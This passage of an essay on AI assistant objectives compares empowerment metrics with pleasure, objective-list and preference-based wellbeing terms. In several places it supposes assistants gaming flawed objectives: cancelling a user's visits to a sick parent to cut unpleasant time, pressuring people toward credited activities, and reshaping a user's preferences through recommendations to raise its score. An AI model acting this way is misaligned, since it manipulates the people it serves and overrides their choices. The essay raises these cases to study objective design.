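Krueger (2009), in *Introduction and Overview*, accepted Hurst's point about negative feelings but noted that positive and negative feelings usually move in opposite directions. He also suggested asking people whether a stretch of time was meaningful or wasted, but doubted that this would capture everything Loewenstein meant. Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues (2009), in *Rejoinder*, said they had never offered a comprehensive measure. They thought the U-index captured much of "what makes life miserable, if not what makes it worthwhile". They expected governments to use it to find areas worth a closer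 look, not to aim at minimizing it.

That is a good defence of a statistic, but not of an assistant's objective. Caring for another adult had the highest U-index of any activity in PATS. An official who saw that figure could ask what carers need, and would already know that abandoning sick parents was not the answer. An assistant that minimized the U-index would do better by cancelling a user's visits to a sick parent and turning on the television. It would have no reason to keep the visits unless another part of its objective gave them value, and the empowerment term might give them little, because a visit to a dying parent may create few new options.

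A term that measures pleasure is subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target. A partial measure can be informative as long as the things it omits usually accompany the things it includes. An assistant that maximizes the measure looks for cases where they don't, because it can raise the measure most easily there.

### Counting only misery

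A designer worried about these problems might still prefer the U-index to a sum of happiness, because it counts only unpleasant time. Once a person's day contains none, the index gives the assistant no reason to turn a contented afternoon into an ecstatic one.

Counting unpleasant hours instead of adding up happiness makes the device from the earlier example less tempting. With PATS figures, dinner scores highest when the weight is between 2.5 and 4.9 bits per unpleasant hour. Below that range the course scores highest, and above it the device does. The upper limit is about twice the lower one, compared with one and a half times when the term adds up happiness. But the incentive to sedate remains strong for someone who is often miserable. In the Texas study, a tenth of the women accounted for 38% of all the unpleasant time.

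A term this modest does little to credit leisure, which was the reason for adding it, because it gives a delightful evening no more credit than a pleasant one. Spending three hours with friends instead of watching television would avoid about 8 unpleasant minutes by the PATS figures and about 4 by the Texas figures. Kahneman and Krueger noticed a similar effect with prayer, which ranks lower on the U-index than on a measure that accounts for how strongly people feel.

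The U-index also ignores how bad an unpleasant episode is. Loewenstein points out that replacing a 10-volt electric shock with a 110-volt one would not change the index, but making the shock last 10% longer would. He applies the same reasoning to people who look after a relative. Help that made the work much less distressing, but still unpleasant on balance, would earn no credit, while help that reduced their hours would earn credit for every hour cut.

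## Would a list of objective goods credit leisure better?

An objective-list term rewards an assistant when a person's life contains certain goods, such as friendship, knowledge or play, however the person feels at the time. The assistant can therefore earn credit when a person is cold and frightened on a climb, but it earns none when a person is in a pleasant drugged haze.

To build such a term, a designer has to name the goods, define when each one is present, measure how much of it there is and decide how much it counts. If the measure is hours, the term joins the option count like this:

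$$J = \mathfrak{E} + \sum_k w_k\, g_k$$

Here $g_k$ is the number of hours in which good $k$ is present, and $w_k$ is the number of bits the assistant would give up for one of those hours. The formula needs no happiness ratings, so the order of survey questions and the zero point of the scale no longer affect the result, though the definitions of the goods affect it a great deal.

### Lists that include play

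The legal philosopher John Finnis lists seven basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, sociability, religion and practical reasonableness (thinking well about how to act). Each is a reason to act that needs no further purpose. Finnis's case for play is that anyone can see the appeal of performances with "no point beyond the performance itself" (quoted in Tollefsen, 2020, *The Good of Play in John Finnis's Natural Law and Natural Rights*). Play in this sense is autotelic, and it may be solitary or social, strenuous or relaxed.

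In 2011 Finnis restated this good as "excellence-in-performance, for its own sake", whether in work or in play. Tollefsen defends the change. The standards of a game come from the game itself, while a doctor's work has to meet a patient's need. But a doctor can also care about practising well for its own sake. Even a child's tea party with an imaginary friend has rules that the child can follow well or badly. Under the new wording, some paid work gets credit, and watching television probably gets none because the viewer isn't performing anything.

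In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (2003), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum works out what a life worthy of human dignity requires and lists ten things a just society owes its citizens. The ninth is "Being able to laugh, to play, to enjoy recreational activities". Television fits easily under recreation, so a designer who copied Nussbaum's wording would credit it, unlike one who copied Finnis's later wording.

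In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits defined playing a game more strictly, as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole but accepts rules against carrying it there because those rules make golf possible.

Suits then imagined a world in which machines met every need and nobody had an illness, a quarrel or an unanswered question, so nobody had to do anything. People who liked carpentry could still build houses by hand, but they would be choosing a slow method for the sake of the activity, which would make it a game. Suits concluded that playing games would fill an ideal life, though the book's hero worries that many people would find life worthless if they believed they were only playing.

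The argument gives a reason to value play apart from its usefulness, but it does not show how much play matters to someone who still has rent to pay. It also gives little reason to value dinner with friends, which usually involves no unnecessary obstacles, so a designer who wants to credit the dinner needs to list friendship as well as play.

### Being able to play and playing

Sen and Nussbaum distinguish functionings from capabilities. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as playing chess or being well fed. A capability is a functioning the person is free to achieve, whether or not they choose to. Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, gives the example of Gandhi, who was as undernourished during his fasts as a famine victim but could have eaten.

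Nussbaum's list consists of capabilities. A designer could credit these or the corresponding functionings, and that choice determines whether the term credits leisure. In the three-hour example, suppose a capability term adds half a bit if the person can still see friends after the evening, and a functioning term adds half a bit for each hour spent with them.

| Evening | Options alone | Plus being able to see friends | Plus hours with friends | Plus hours with friends or learning |
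|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 3 | 3.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Dinner with friends | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Television | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |

Crediting the capability adds the same half bit to every evening, because the friends will still be there tomorrow, so the course still wins by 1 bit. The option count already included dinner as something the person could do, and the new term also fails to distinguish having dinner from being able to have it. Friendships lapse without contact, which would justify an occasional dinner as upkeep. But if the friends were moving abroad for good the next morning, there would be nothing left to keep up, and their last dinner would get no extra credit.

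Crediting the functioning puts dinner ahead if the designer leaves out knowledge, which is also on Finnis's list. Crediting the three hours of learning as well restores the course's lead of 1 bit. Dinner then wins only if an hour of friendship is worth at least a third of a bit more than an hour of learning, or if the same hour can count towards two goods. Finnis regards friends who swap jokes as sharing in play, so a designer could credit all three hours of dinner as both friendship and play, which would raise dinner to 5 bits.

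An assistant rewarded for each hour someone spends on listed goods also has a reason to steer people toward those goods. If the term credits time with friends but not learning, the assistant gains half a bit whenever it gets someone to go to dinner with friends instead of the course they would have chosen. It could book the table, send reminders and play down the course.

Nussbaum makes capabilities the political target partly to rule out such pressure. Compulsory voting, for example, would violate the beliefs of the Amish, who think it is wrong to take part in politics but support other citizens' right to vote. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) writes that a society should promote opportunities that people may or may not use, and that "the choice is theirs".

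Functionings are sometimes the better thing to look at. Robeyns (2005), in *The Capability Approach*, points out that injuries from domestic violence show that the victim was not able to be safe, since nobody chooses to be beaten at home. A boxer's injuries don't show this, because boxers choose to fight. Leisure is usually closer to the boxing case, in that the outcome alone doesn't show what the person was able to do. A contented hermit and a carer who cannot leave the house may both have empty social calendars, and an assistant that only counted hours would treat them alike.

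### Does forced play count?

The historian Johan Huizinga, whom Finnis quotes, called play a "free activity", and Suits's definition requires the attempt to be voluntary. On either account, an office quiz that staff must attend is not play for those who would rather go home, though it might become play for anyone who got drawn in.

Scheduling does not by itself stop an activity from being play. Huizinga also thought that play happens within its own limits of time and space, and a tennis match every Tuesday at seven is still play if both players want to be there.

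Sen's example of Natasha shows why the distinction is hard to build into a score. Natasha has decided to go out for the evening. The authorities violate her freedom if they order her to stay in, but they also violate it if they order her to go out, even though she would have gone anyway. Sen calls this a loss of process freedom, which concerns how something comes about, and argues that capabilities cannot adequately measure it. Hours of leisure can't measure it either, because a compulsory evening out lasts as long as a free one.

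A designer could require willingness by crediting an evening only if the person could have declined without penalty. This would rule out orders but would be less effective against an assistant that made people feel guilty about turning their friends down, because those people would go willingly.

### Who writes the list?

Sen has discussed many capabilities but refuses to endorse one final list, because anything left off it would get zero weight whatever the purpose and social conditions. Weights also depend on circumstances. Food deserves priority when people are starving, and shelter may deserve more when they are well fed but homeless. Sen also rejects a strict priority order among capabilities, which would be as extreme as one between empowerment and wellbeing. Finally, Sen objects that a list made entirely by theorists would give the public no say in what belongs on it.

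Nussbaum replies that praising freedom in general gives no guidance, because some freedoms are trivial, such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet, and others are bad, such as harassing a colleague. The strength of people's wishes doesn't show which freedoms matter either. Some motorcyclists would pay a lot to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote. Nussbaum therefore wants a definite list, open to revision and stated in general terms that each country can make specific.

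This objection applies fully to an option-counting metric, which counts the freedom to harass someone as much as the freedom to see a friend. Sen's objection applies to a designer who gives the same list to millions of users.

Robeyns (2003), in *Sen's Capability Approach and Gender Inequality*, argues for a procedure for drawing up lists instead of a single definitive list. Its five criteria are that the list's author should state and defend it openly, justify the method behind it, match its level of detail to the context, draft an ideal version before a practical one, and include everything important. Robeyns used this procedure to study gender inequality in Western societies, and the resulting list includes leisure activities.

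A procedure also involves judgments about value. Jansson (2015), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, observes that Sen treats public deliberation as valuable before any deliberation has taken place. Robeyns notes that it is also unclear how the public would deliberate in practice or who would make sure that everyone had a fair say. An assistant that serves one person avoids some of this difficulty, because it can ask that person.

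### An assistant grounded in freedoms

In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) turn capabilities into conditions on how AI systems may treat people. They represent a person's freedom as a set $Q$ of combinations of functionings, each describing a life the person could lead. Some of these lives meet a minimum standard on all ten of Nussbaum's capabilities, including play. An interaction is impermissible if it leaves someone who could previously lead such a life unable to lead any life that meets the standard.

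Another condition protects what the person cares about. Let $v$ score a life on each of the person's considered goals separately, and let $M(Q,v)$ be their best available lives, meaning those that no other available life beats on one goal while at least matching on the rest. If $Q'$ is the set of lives available after the interaction, then

$$\forall\, b \in M(Q,v)\ \ \exists\, b' \in Q' : \ v(b') \succeq v(b)$$

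The condition requires that for each of the best lives available to the person before the assistant acted, some life still available is at least as good on every goal. Suppose an assistant fills someone's calendar in a way that opens up a thousand new outcomes but rules out regular evenings with friends. If those evenings are essential to all of the person's best lives, and nothing else can replace them, the assistant has violated the condition, even though a count of the person's options would rise sharply.

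London and Heidari also distinguish trivial benefits from meaningful ones. A smart speaker that plays music without a phone adds an option, but for many users it supports neither the basic capabilities nor their life plans.

This framework protects access to leisure better than a count does, but it does not credit leisure while it is happening. Its conditions apply before a person chooses, and London and Heidari say they do not apply to the result. If dinner and the course are both still open, the framework does not rank one above the other. A designer also could not simply add it to a score in bits, because London and Heidari reject the assumption that one scale can measure every part of a life. They do not currently intend anyone to automate their criteria, and they expect that doing so would raise serious ethical and technical problems.

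Heitzig and Potham remark that this approach requires a deep understanding of meaning, and that compiling its list of fundamental capabilities is difficult. Their own metric mainly uses structural information about which actions lead to which states. A structural model might show that four people sat around a table for three hours, but distinguishing a reunion of old friends from a tense family meeting requires some understanding of what they said. Language models make that easier, but even a model that recognized every friendship would not settle whether friendship belongs on the list or how much it should count.

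### A couch, a mountain and a party

Hedonic and objective-list terms differ most clearly when a person's enjoyment doesn't match their activity. If someone's friends have drifted away and they have become content with television every evening, a hedonic term no longer registers the loss, while a list that includes friendship registers it for as long as the person lacks friends. The same list would also give a lower score to someone who needs a quiet week on the couch after an illness, unless the designer counted rest as part of health.

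Mountaineering is a case in favour of the list. Suppose a climber would rate eight hours of cold and exhaustion at 2 and eight hours of television at 4. A hedonic term scores the television 16 rating-hours higher, although ratings of meaning might narrow or reverse the gap. On a list, all eight hours of the climb can count as play. The climb fits Suits's definition especially well if the climber has turned down a cable car to the same summit.

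But life and health are on the list too, so a designer would have to decide how many hours of play justify a given risk of death. London and Heidari say a society might reasonably prohibit climbing steep mountains without safety gear, for example.

Ben would rather read than go to a party, so a hedonic term based on his own ratings would serve him better than a list of objective goods. A list that credited company but not reading would rank the party higher. If it credited reading equally, as knowledge or aesthetic experience, the two evenings would tie. London and Heidari describe a writer who values long hours alone at a computer, and Ben may likewise be someone who wouldn't benefit from more company.

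### Paternalism and personal weights

Critics say objective lists are paternalistic because somebody else decides what is good for a competent adult. This objection is stronger against an assistant that uses such a list than against a philosopher who proposes one, because the assistant can regularly act on it.

London and Heidari accept paternalism only in rare cases. In their example, a man absorbed in conversation steps onto a downtown train, and his friend, who knows he wants to go uptown, pulls him off. They think such interference is justified when four conditions hold:

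- The friend knows what the man would choose if he were well informed and thinking clearly.
- The man is unaware of a fact that would change his choice.
- There is no way to tell him in time.
- The interference does not burden him more than the mistake would.

An assistant that cancelled someone's course to make time for friends would nearly always fail the third condition, because it could instead tell them that they had not seen their friends for a month.

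Defenders can reply that a short list of varied goods leaves plenty of choice if each person sets the weights. Finnis's theory allows this. Lex Christianorum (2011), a blog on natural law, quotes Finnis as holding that no basic good has objective priority over the others, although each person has their own order of priority. If Ben weights company at 0.1 bits an hour and reading at 0.5, an evening at home scores 1.2 bits higher than the party.

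Capping the credit would reduce the pressure further. Nussbaum's list guarantees each capability up to a threshold. A designer could apply this idea to functionings by crediting time with friends at half a bit an hour for only the first six hours a week, with no credit for learning. Over seven free evenings, the assistant would then choose dinners with friends on two and courses on the other five, and it would have no reason to press for a third dinner.

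The reply answers much of the charge, but not all of it. Nussbaum would still object to weights that let a large gain in one good make up for falling below the minimum in another. Someone who cares about something the designer left out also cannot give it any weight, which is a smaller version of Sen's complaint about fixed lists.

Personal weights also need a source. If people state them, the term increasingly measures what they want. If the assistant infers them from how people spent past evenings, it may conclude that someone who has taken a course every night for a year cares little for their friends, when the person may only have needed the qualification.

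## Could people's own preferences supply the credit?

A preference-based wellbeing term rewards an assistant when a person gets what they want. It requires evidence of what that person wants, which a designer could look for in prices, answers to questions or behaviour. It doesn't require a list of goods or data on how other people felt.

### The price of an hour

In *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, Becker (1965) noted that economists already counted lost earnings as part of the cost of schooling. He argued that they should do the same for everything else people do outside work. An evening at the theatre, for example, costs the ticket plus whatever the person could have earned in that time. In the traditional analysis of work and leisure, the whole cost of leisure is lost earnings.

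People's choices about how much to work put a dollar value on their leisure. If someone earns $25 an hour after tax and can work as long as they like, they will stop when another hour of leisure is worth $25 to them. A three-hour evening off is then worth at least $75.

Goldszmidt, List and colleagues (2020), in *The Value of Time in the United States*, checked this kind of figure by randomly varying prices and waiting times on the ride-hailing service Lyft. Customers valued an hour at about $19, or 75% of the average after-tax wage. The US government's 1997 rule values an hour of personal travel at half of a typical household's hourly income, or about $14 according to WOSU (2020). Both figures are for time spent waiting or travelling, so they measure what people would pay to avoid a dull hour, which may differ from what a good hour is worth to them.

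Valuing free time at a person's wage also gives every free hour the same value. Dinner with friends, television and the course all take up the same unpaid evening, so each gets an extra $75 and the course still leads by 1 bit. If the designer treats the course as work and credits only the other two, dinner and television tie.

Becker's full cost, which adds the value of time to the money spent, can separate them. If time is valued at $25 an hour, someone who spends $40 and three hours on dinner has shown that the evening is worth at least $115 to them. But a free three-hour picnic with the same friends would count for only $75, and a $40 meal eaten alone over three hours would count for as much as the dinner. The designer would also need a dollar price for one bit of empowerment, and no market sets one.

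### France and the United States

Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, use the wage to credit leisure when they compare living standards. They ask what fraction of American consumption would leave a person as well off in the United States as they would be in another country. In their main calculation, a year of life has the value

$$u = \bar{u} + \log C + v(\ell), \qquad v(\ell) = -\frac{\theta}{2}(1-\ell)^2$$

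Here $C$ is consumption, $\ell$ is the share of waking hours not spent working, and $\bar{u}$ is a constant that sets the value of being alive. The number $\theta$ determines how much work detracts from life. Jones and Klenow set $\theta$ at 14.2, assuming that the average American aged 25 to 55 works until another hour is no longer worth the after-tax wage.

Averaged over everyone, including people without jobs, Americans worked 877 hours a year and the French 535. Out of 5,840 waking hours, those are shares of 0.150 and 0.092, so the French advantage in leisure is

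$$\frac{14.2}{2}\left(0.150^2 - 0.092^2\right) \approx 0.10$$

Since consumption enters as a logarithm, this equals the effect of about 10% more consumption. Jones and Klenow's own figure, which also discounts later years of life, is 0.083, or about 9%. French income per person was 67% of the American level, but French welfare was 92% of the American level on their measure. Without the extra leisure, it would have been about 84%. Longer lives and less inequality also raise the French score.

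The calculation counts housework as leisure, so the 342 hours get the same credit whether people spend them with friends or doing laundry. A government could use the method to value shorter working hours, but an assistant could not use it to choose between two ways of spending a free evening.

### What people say they would choose

Asking people to choose between particular options avoids that problem. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave 2,699 people hypothetical choices between two options. The participants were 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 Cornell University students. Most said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier, while others answered only one of these questions.

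The two answers matched 83% of the time, but the mismatches followed a pattern. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, people were more likely to choose the money than to expect greater happiness from it. Several scenarios involved leisure or enjoyable work:

| Option | Expected to be happier with it | Would choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Live near friends for 20% less pay, instead of among strangers for 10% more | 64% | 52% |
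| Stay up another hour with friends, instead of going to bed | 68% | 79% |
| Attend a sociable college, instead of a more selective but isolated one | 44% | 25% |
| Take an interesting internship, instead of a boring one that helps a career | 62% | 30% |

The first row covers the Denver patients. The other rows cover the students, excluding those who expected no difference in happiness. Students favoured late-night company with friends even more when choosing than when predicting their own happiness. When a career was at stake, about a third of them would have taken the boring internship even though they expected the interesting one to make them happier.

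Asking the same people which option they would choose and which would make them happier may exaggerate the gap, because it can make them think their answers should differ. The percentage choosing an option differed from the percentage expecting to be happier with it by an average of 10.8 points when the same people answered both questions, and by 7.4 points when different people did. The choices were also hypothetical.

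The students then compared the options on eleven other aspects of life. A one-point advantage in expected happiness moved their choices by 0.46 points on a six-point scale. The same advantage in sense of purpose moved them by 0.12, and in control over their lives by 0.08. Happiness therefore counted nearly six times as much as control, the aspect closest to empowerment. This ratio is a rough hint about the exchange rate that the combined objective needs, but empowerment is measured in bits rather than points on a seven-point scale, and the comparison assumes that the students used all the scales alike.

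Adding stated choices to an option count can also count the same options twice. Students presumably chose the boring internship for the jobs it could lead to. If someone prefers the course to dinner for the same reason, their preference already includes the value of the extra options that the empowerment term counts. The designer could avoid this by asking which evening the person would prefer if both led to the same future, but that is close to asking which evening they would enjoy more.

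### Learning from behaviour

An assistant could instead infer preferences from what people do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set out one such approach, the assistance game, in 2016. The assistant tries to serve a person's goals but starts out unsure what they are, and learns about them through interaction. Heitzig and Potham object that this requires a true set of preferences to exist and to be identifiable from the evidence.

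Suppose an assistant thinks someone is equally likely to prefer evenings with friends or evenings of television, and expects them to do what they prefer four times out of five. After one evening of television, it puts the chance that they prefer television at 80%, and after three in a row, at 98%.

Heitzig and Potham suggest that such beliefs could enter the power metric itself. They propose replacing its equal sum over possible goals with an average under a prior, which is a set of probabilities that the assistant revises as it learns:

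$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} p(g)\, C_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

Here $p(g)$ is the probability that the person holds goal $g$. If all goals are equally probable, the metric ranks situations as it did before. If one goal has probability 1, only the chance of attaining that goal matters, and the assistant acts as if it knows what the person wants. Designers could choose a point between these extremes by adjusting how fast the assistant learns and unlearns.

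### Does the prior credit the evening?

In the example, the course leads to 8 outcomes, dinner to 4 and television to 4, for a total of 16 different outcomes. We can treat each outcome as a goal and add a seventeenth, being at dinner with friends tonight. A person at dinner has attained that goal and can still reach 4 others, while a person in the course can reach 8.

With equal probabilities, the course scores higher. If the dinner goal has a probability of 20% and each of the others 5%, the goals within reach add up to 40% on both evenings, so the dinner and the course tie. Above 20%, the dinner scores higher. A high prior would also help to protect the dinner from being cancelled beforehand. At 50%, cancelling it would lower the score by 1.4 bits, compared with 0.5 if all 17 goals were equally probable.

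These scores describe single moments, but Heitzig and Potham's objective adds up power over time. With the dinner goal at 50%, dinner leads the course by about 1.3 bits an hour, or 4 bits over three hours. When the friends go home, the goal lapses and the course leads by 1 bit an hour. If the hourly scores are just added, the course catches up four hours later. Heitzig and Potham's sum gives extra weight to moments of low power, so under it the course would catch up sooner.

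Even during dinner, most of the credit is for access. An attained goal scores 1. Because the metric discounts delay, a goal that is certain and one step away scores 0.98, given a discount factor of 0.99 and an exponent of 2. Someone who spent three hours outside the restaurant, free to walk in at any moment, would get 98% of the credit for being at dinner, and might keep more of their other options open.

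The designer could redefine the goal as having had dinner with friends this week, so that it remains met after everyone goes home. But then the person would earn full credit on arrival, and staying ten minutes would count as much as staying three hours. To reward time spent with friends, the designer would have to include a duration in the goal.

### When choices are poor evidence

People's working hours reflect their preferences only if they can choose those hours. If an employer offers forty hours a week or nothing, a worker may value another free hour at far more than the wage. An unemployed person may value a free hour at far less. *Not all leisure is created equal* (Gautham, Hetschko and Howley, 2024) makes this point about free time that people did not choose.

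They also used the American time-use survey to examine whether people in richer families enjoy leisure more. People with twice the family income were happier during leisure by only about 4% of a standard deviation, and the relationship held only in the lower part of the income distribution. A price based on wages would double if the extra income came from higher pay. That matters little for an assistant serving one person, but an assistant using such prices to manage a household calendar would protect the higher earner's evenings first.

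People's preferences can also rest on mistaken forecasts. *Ecological Engineering* argues that people predict their own happiness badly because they overlook how quickly they get used to things, and cites the strong preference for income as an example. The results of Benjamin and colleagues count against part of this explanation, because many people who chose the money did not expect it to make them happier and so must have wanted it for some other reason. Their forecasts could still be wrong, and the mismatch described earlier between diaries and general ratings of activities suggests that people can misjudge even familiar pleasures.

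Habit is harder to detect, because habitual behaviour can look like a sensible response to prices. Becker observed that even impulsive or habit-bound households would tend to work more if their pay rose and their other income fell enough to offset the gain, so this response doesn't prove that people chose their hours thoughtfully. Someone who opens a video app every night and regrets it leaves the same record as someone who loves the videos. If a designer treated hours watched as a measure of preference, much of the credit for leisure would go to television.

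The assistant could allow for habit when it infers what a person prefers. Heitzig and Potham describe a model of human behaviour that mixes habitual actions with roughly rational ones. Suppose the assistant in the earlier example assumed that the person turned on the television out of habit half the time, regardless of preference. Three evenings of television would then raise the chance that they prefer it to only 77%, instead of 98%. But the assistant couldn't tell from those evenings alone whether half is the right share.

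### Preferences that shrink or shift

People may also stop wanting what they cannot have, which philosophers call adaptive preference. Suppose someone's friends drift away and, after a lonely year, the person stops trying to arrange dinners. A learning assistant would lower its prior on evenings with friends and so have less reason to help restore them. With fewer invitations, the person would go out even less, which would seem to confirm the lower estimate. The equal sum over goals avoids this problem because it gives friendship the same weight whether or not the person has given up on it.

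Low income could have a similar effect. Gautham and colleagues found that measures of stress and how people rated their lives explained much of the gap in leisure enjoyment between richer and poorer people. An assistant that saw a poor person get little from an evening off might infer that the person cares little for leisure, when money worries had spoiled the evening.

An assistant can also raise its score by changing the preferences it is supposed to serve. Suppose it assigns a 50% probability to the person wanting an evening with friends, who are all busy, and 50% to their wanting television, which is available. The score is $\log_2 0.5$, or −1 bit. If weeks of well-chosen recommendations shift those probabilities to 10% and 90%, the score rises by about 0.85 bits, to −0.15, even though the person can't do anything new.

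Heitzig and Potham acknowledge the related difficulty that a prediction used to make decisions can alter what it predicts. One remedy is to score each action with the prior the assistant held before acting, so that it gains nothing by moving the person's goals towards whatever is easy to provide. But an assistant that never updated that prior would keep serving the person's old wishes after they had honestly changed their mind. If it updated the prior every month, it could still gain in later months by slowly persuading the person, so the designer has to decide which changes of mind the assistant should respect.

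### The authority of a considered choice

None of these problems shows that a table of ratings should overrule what a person decides after thinking it over. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* asks whether choices that go against happiness are mistakes. A student who takes a boring internship while expecting to enjoy another more has already considered the difference in enjoyment. An assistant that cited strangers' average ratings would give the student weaker information about something they had already considered.

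People also differ in how much happiness they want. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* reports that 97% of participants thought it ideal to be happy rather than unhappy. But the ideal level varied between cultures, and tended to be highest in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic ones. A term that always rewards a higher rating would push some people past the level they consider ideal.

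The simplest way to respect a considered choice is to ask for it. In *Choice Matters More with Others*, 85 people imagined being at home in various situations and rated how satisfied they would be. Being with others scored 5.95 if they had chosen it and 3.05 if they had not. Being alone scored 5.58 if chosen and 3.28 if not. Choice raised ratings by more than two points, while company added less than half a point even when people had chosen it. Although the situations were imagined, the results suggest that an assistant could learn more by asking "Do you want company tonight?" than by reading "dinner" in a calendar.

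Asking people can also reveal reasons that their behaviour doesn't show. Someone who has taken a course every night can explain that they needed the qualification and miss their friends. Ben can say that he would rather read. Benjamin and colleagues used a wording that helps with habits. After asking people what they would choose, they asked many of them a second question, which used the phrase "want yourself to choose". A person who expects to watch videos all evening may answer that they would want themselves to call a friend.

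An assistant might ask such questions even without a wellbeing term. In one of Heitzig and Potham's calculations, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and the assistant does best by asking for confirmation once before acting. An assistant that maximized the original channel-capacity measure would have no reason to ask, because that measure doesn't account for human mistakes.

But asking people what they want works only as well as they can answer. Someone who has got used to evenings alone may sincerely say they don't want company, and a person may sincerely ask for more television after an assistant has spent months steering them towards it.

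## Do these additions bring back the specification problem?

With any version of the wellbeing term, the assistant acts on somebody's judgment about what makes a life go well. Empowerment was meant to make such judgments unnecessary, so adding a term for pleasure, listed goods or preferences seems to remove its main advantage.

### Four choices for every addition

Each version of the term needs a theory of welfare, a measure, a weight and a rule for differences between people. An error in any one of them can make the assistant do harm.

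| Input | Pleasure | Listed goods | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of welfare | Feeling good is what matters | Certain goods matter, enjoyed or not | Getting what one wants is what matters |
| If it is wrong, the assistant... | Cancels visits to a dying parent | Presses company on a contented hermit | Helps people do things they regret |
| Measure | Ratings of moments | Hours in which each good is present | Prices, answers or past behaviour |
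| If it is wrong, the assistant... | Improves the ratings but not the evenings | Counts a tense family meal as friendship | Mistakes a habit for a wish |
| Weight | Bits per rating-hour | Bits per hour of each good | Bits per dollar, or a probability for each goal |
| If it is wrong, the assistant... | Never books dinner, or gives up every option for pleasure | Lets one good crowd out the rest | Serves one likely wish and closes off the others |
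| Rule for differences | How to compare people's use of the scale | Who may change the list and its weights | How far to generalize from other people |
| If it is wrong, the assistant... | Sends Ben, who would rather read, to a party | Gives Ben no credit for reading | Treats a new user like the average one |

Improving one input to the objective does not fix problems with the others. Even a perfect record of someone's pleasure would give the assistant no reason to keep up the visits to the parent. Evidence helps least with setting the weight on wellbeing, because no observation can show how many options an enjoyable hour should be worth.

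A designer can avoid all four choices by setting the weight to zero, but that is still a choice of weight. It means that an hour with friends counts for zero bits, apart from anything the hour leads to.

### What empowerment already assumes

Someone who favours a wellbeing term can also reply that an empowerment objective already requires such choices. To calculate a person's empowerment, a designer must choose a way to divide the world into states, a time horizon and a model of the person. The goal-based version also needs a set of possible goals.

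How the assistant's model divides outcomes into states can decide the result. In the running example, the course leaves 8 outcomes within reach and dinner leaves 4. If the model records only which trade a person works in, and the course's 8 outcomes fall into 4 trades, the course drops from 3 bits to 2 and ties with dinner.

It also matters whether outcomes are states of the world or what the person perceives. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell prefers to count states of the world because a mirror gives a creature a lot of influence over its own perceptions. A commenter replied with a harder case, in which a box encrypts everything a person does and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Every action would lead to a different world, so the person's empowerment would be enormous, but they could not steer towards any world they wanted.

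Choosing the time horizon involves a judgment about what matters. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, by Myers and colleagues, gives the example of a family who decide to have a child and then have far fewer choices of where to go on vacation. Myers and colleagues do not want an assistant to interfere with that decision. Over a few years the child reduces the parents' options, though over several decades a grown son or daughter might restore some.

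Cannell points out that some sequence of keystrokes would give almost anyone control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. An empowerment measure that counts every possible sequence would score people as if they already had the money. When modeling a person, the designer therefore has to decide which actions that person could realistically find.

Heitzig and Potham build human error into their metric, which changes how many options their assistant offers. If a person picks the option they want $r$ times as often as any other single option, the best menu in their model has about $(r-1)/(\zeta-1)$ options, where $\zeta$ is the exponent that favors reliable goals. With $\zeta = 2$, the assistant would offer 7 options to someone with an $r$ of 8 and 19 to someone with an $r$ of 20. An assistant that maximized channel capacity would offer as many as possible. Heitzig and Potham's full objective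 has six parameters that they call normative, including one for how strongly the assistant protects the people with the least power.

The reply only partly succeeds, because these choices differ in kind. How often people make mistakes is a factual question that a designer can check by observing them, but observation can't settle how important friendship is. The horizon and the division into states aren't purely factual either, though, since they determine which losses the assistant detects.

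### A theorem with a flat prior

Myers and colleagues prove the clearest link between empowerment and what people want. They suppose that a person has some reward function and picks actions with higher reward more often. For a sufficiently long horizon,

$$\mathcal{E}_\gamma(\pi_H, \pi_R)^{1/2} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, \mathcal{J}^{\gamma}_{\pi_R}(\pi_H)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is effective empowerment and $\mathcal{J}$ is the person's reward, averaged over all the reward functions they might have. The number $\beta$ measures how consistently they choose well, and $e$ is about 2.718. Under the inequality, the average reward is at least $(e/\beta)\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$. An assistant that quadruples effective empowerment doubles this lower bound, but the average reward may still fall as long as it stays above the bound.

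The proof assumes that the person could eventually reach every state, which fails whenever something is gone for good, such as dinner with a friend who has died. It also assumes that every reward function that divides a fixed amount of reward among the states is equally likely.

That uniformity is itself an assumption about what people want. Suppose there are 100 states, including dinner with friends and an evening in a waiting room. Under a uniform spread, each state is the favourite of 1% of the imagined people, and half of them would prefer the waiting room to the dinner. The assumption also depends on how the designer divides the world into states. If the states are one evening with friends and forty films, as in the earlier list, about 98% of the imagined people like a film best.

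Myers and colleagues say that the spread of reward functions can be read as a prior over the person's objective. On that reading, their theorem describes an assistant with a preference-based objective that gives every state an equal chance of being what the person wants. A flat prior is useful because it requires no data about the individual and the assistant can't raise its score by changing the person's tastes, but it is still a prior, and it describes most people poorly.

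If the assumption is false, the theorem's guarantee no longer applies, but empowerment may still work. Myers and colleagues also tested their method in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The game rewards finished dishes, so the reward is far from uniform. With a simulated human cook in a cramped kitchen, the empowering assistant scored 91.3 on average, compared with 69.3 for an assistant that acted at random and 39.2 for one that inferred the cook's reward. It also did best in the other two kitchens. But a cook with more influence over ingredients and stoves can usually finish more dishes, whereas influence and reward are not so closely linked during an evening with friends.

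### What happens to the things an objective omits?

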